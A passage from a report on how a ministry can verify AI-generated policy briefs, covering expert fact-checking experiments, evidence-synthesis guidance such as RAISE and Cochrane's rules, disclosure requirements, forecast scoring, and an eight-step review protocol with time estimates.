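All of this eventually depends on a person checking the report, and people are worse at that than one might hope. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. Each specialist had published in the area and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and full payment depended on passing them. The specialists got only 60.8 percent of the test claims right. Four out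 of five of these claims contained a planted error, so the specialists probably missed many errors.

The specialists did much better when they settled disputes. AI agents checked the same claims and had to submit evidence whenever they disagreed with the specialist's verdict. The specialist then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9 percent.

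Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again. The claims were also factual, so the result may not apply to recommendations. It is still the best experimental support for any form of human review described here. The method resembles a debate, in which two sides argue and a person judges, except that each side must produce evidence. An official should therefore spend less time reading a report from start to finish and more time settling specific disputes about it.

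Just reading a report fails as a safeguard partly because readers rely on it too much. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers often took the mere presence of citations as proof. A large number of claims can also be persuasive in itself, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in an experiment. A reviewer who starts with a fluent 40-page report sees its framing, choice of sources and answer before checking any of them.

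To reduce this, the reviewer can write down a provisional answer, the main reasons for it, and what evidence would change it before opening the report. The reviewer then reads the report and explains any change of mind. Zhou's experiment supports this order of work for models, but whether it helps officials as much is a guess. This adds an hour or two to the review. It won't help a reviewer who clings to a wrong first answer, and an official who knows nothing about testing will have little to write down.

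People and models can also catch relevant studies that the other misses. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomized trial in which people who screened abstracts alone missed 13 percent of the relevant studies. It suggests using AI as a second screener. If the AI missed 10 percent, and its misses were independent of the person's, the pair would miss 1.3 percent. In practice they would miss more, because both are likely to overlook the same badly written abstracts.

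### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison, the review that used AI took about 27 fewer hours, even with the extra revisions. If that review had contained 200 claims, spending just over eight minutes checking each one would have used up the time saved. Huang and colleagues report that a difficult scientific claim can take a specialist hours to check, and that a single report can contain hundreds of claims.

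Fixing a weak draft also takes time. Hong and colleagues note about Epoch's October test that a person still has to find and correct each mistake.

A ministry that checks everything may save no time. It can save time by checking the claims that matter and a sample of the rest, but some minor errors will then get through. Or it can spend the same number of hours and use AI to aim for a better brief, with more sources and more objections considered.

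### Scoring forecasts later

Recording forecasts is meant to reduce overconfidence, and is the only safeguard here that improves with time. When the brief is finished, the official writes down each forecast with its probability, the model's name and version, the date on which the question will resolve and exactly what will count as a yes. "At least three developers will publish an outside tester's full report by 30 June 2027" can be scored, whereas "Outside testing will become more common" is too vague. Someone who did not write the brief should do the scoring.

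Small differences in skill take hundreds of questions to detect, but gross overconfidence takes far fewer. Suppose a model gives each of 20 independent events a 90 percent chance, and only 12 happen. A well-calibrated forecaster making the same predictions would see 12 or fewer happen about once in 2,400 attempts.

The scores come too late for the current brief and may describe a model that the ministry no longer uses. They also provide little evidence about rare disasters. But the work takes perhaps an hour per brief, and the record would show whether the ministry's own officials forecast better than the models, which the ministry probably doesn't know.

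### Rules for institutions

Officials under pressure will skip these steps unless they are required to follow them. The most developed rules come from evidence synthesis in health and related fields, where more than 30 authors wrote the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) guidance. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, describe how it grew from an online survey with 164 responses and a first version in September 2024 into three papers. The guidance is expert opinion about good practice, informed by tests of particular tools.

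RAISE distinguishes verification from validation, a distinction ministries often miss. Verification means checking the outputs, as when a person reads every sentence a model drafted. Validation means testing whether the tool works well enough on the review at hand, for instance by comparing its decisions with people's on a sample, and then relying on it for the rest. Tran and colleagues validated their model's classifications.

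The guidance sorts uses of AI into five levels, from acceptable to not acceptable. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarizes the April 2026 version stage by stage. The company sells AI tools for reviews and states that the summary is its own interpretation. According to this summary, AI search should only supplement a traditional search, because some AI tools return fewer than half of the studies a traditional search finds. Reviewers should validate AI screening within the review and check extracted data for invented or missing values. They should not use language models to combine numerical results across studies at all. Thomas and Hair make the general point that summarising research is not the same as synthesizing it.

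In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains how Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, applies the guidance. All tools based on language models currently fall under "proceed with mitigations", so reviewers have to verify the output or validate the tool. Reasons to reject a tool include that it has no published validation in a relevant setting or is supported only by the developer's own studies. By that standard, a ministry would have to test almost any research agent itself before relying on it for AI governance.

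There is no agreement on how well AI tools must perform, but Cochrane's CESAR study, which is trying them on about 15 review updates, set its limits in advance. It will drop a tool that finds fewer than 80 percent of relevant studies in screening, captures less than 92 percent of the data in extraction, or makes major errors in more than 3 percent of extractions. It will also drop tools that could not plausibly reach a higher target. For the ministry, setting limits before anyone sees the results matters more than the exact numbers.

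Flemyng and colleagues' position statement, which four evidence-synthesis organizations published jointly, makes authors responsible for everything in a review, including the decision to use AI. Authors must report any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement, such as choosing studies, extracting data or summarizing the strength of the evidence, but they generally don't have to report using AI to correct spelling. They must name the tool, its version and the dates of use, and explain what the tool did, why its use was justified, how people checked it and what its limits are. They must also declare any interest they have in the tool. Academic publishers have similar rules. For example, Avis and colleagues report that Springer does not accept a language model as an author and wants its use documented in the methods section.

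Disclosure is meant to reveal reliance on a model. If three think tanks disclose that they used the same agent, a minister can see that their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looked. But disclosure doesn't correct errors, and the South African draft policy would still have contained fictitious references if it had disclosed the use of AI. A named person who had to confirm that every reference existed would probably have caught them. This check works only if that person has the time to do it and the authority to delay publication. A senior official's signature doesn't replace it if the official never opened the sources.

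These rules apply to people who publish with particular journals and organizations, and most government briefs are not systematic reviews. The rules may spread, however. In April 2026, Thomas and Hair presented RAISE to a project that is updating the US standards for systematic reviews in health care (National Academies, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, 2026). A ministry can already require a named author and a disclosure statement for its own briefs.

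Even people who know the subject need someone to check their references. *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, an early draft by Grainger and Singsaas for a Norwegian research institute, misstates what RAISE stands for, spelling it out as a "Reporting Guideline", even though Grainger co-wrote the position statement.

### A protocol for the ministry's brief

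The table applies these safeguards to a 200-claim brief on outside testing, with ten claims that carry the recommendation. The hours are rough guesses.

| Step | What the ministry does | Hours | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer writes a provisional answer before seeing any AI output | 2 | Experiments on models; reasoning for people |
| 2 | Agents from two companies answer a neutral question, and one also answers two opposed wordings | 1 | Experiments show that answers differ; reasoning that comparing them improves the brief |
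| 3 | Software tests every link and quotation, and a model from another company flags claims that the quotations don't support | 1 | Experiments, mostly on medical and general questions |
| 4 | The reviewer opens the source for each of the ten claims that carry the recommendation | 10 | Arithmetic and reasoning |
| 5 | The reviewer checks 30 of the other claims, chosen at random | 4 | Arithmetic, if the reviewer recognizes errors |
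| 6 | A model argues against the main conclusions, and the reviewer rules on each objection | 3 | Experiments on factual claims; reasoning for recommendations |
| 7 | A named official signs the brief and discloses how the ministry used AI | 1 | Expert guidance and reasoning |
| 8 | The official records the forecasts for someone else to score later | 1 | Scoring is well tested; reasoning that it improves later briefs |

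These steps take 23 hours in total, most of the 27 hours that AI saved in the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison. If the ministry has to cut something, it should drop the random audit before it drops the ten claims in step 4. Steps 2 and 3 take so little time that it should keep them in any case.

The ministry should also decide in advance what it will do with the results. If one of the ten claims fails, the reviewer works out the recommendation again without it before continuing. Suppose the draft opposes a testing law because testers can already publish whatever they find, but the cited source is an agreement that requires the developer's approval before they publish. That removes a reason for opposing the law, and nobody should look for a new citation to save the sentence. If the random audit finds an error, the reviewer checks every other claim that relies on the same source, since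 errors tend to cluster. If the reviewer finds a second error, they check the whole brief or send it back.

To test whether the reviewer notices mistakes, a colleague can add five false claims to the list for step 5 and remove them afterwards, much as in *DeepFact*. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of errors has about a 77 percent chance of catching all five, while one who catches 60 percent has only about an 8 percent chance. If the reviewer misses two or more, someone else should repeat steps 4 and 5.
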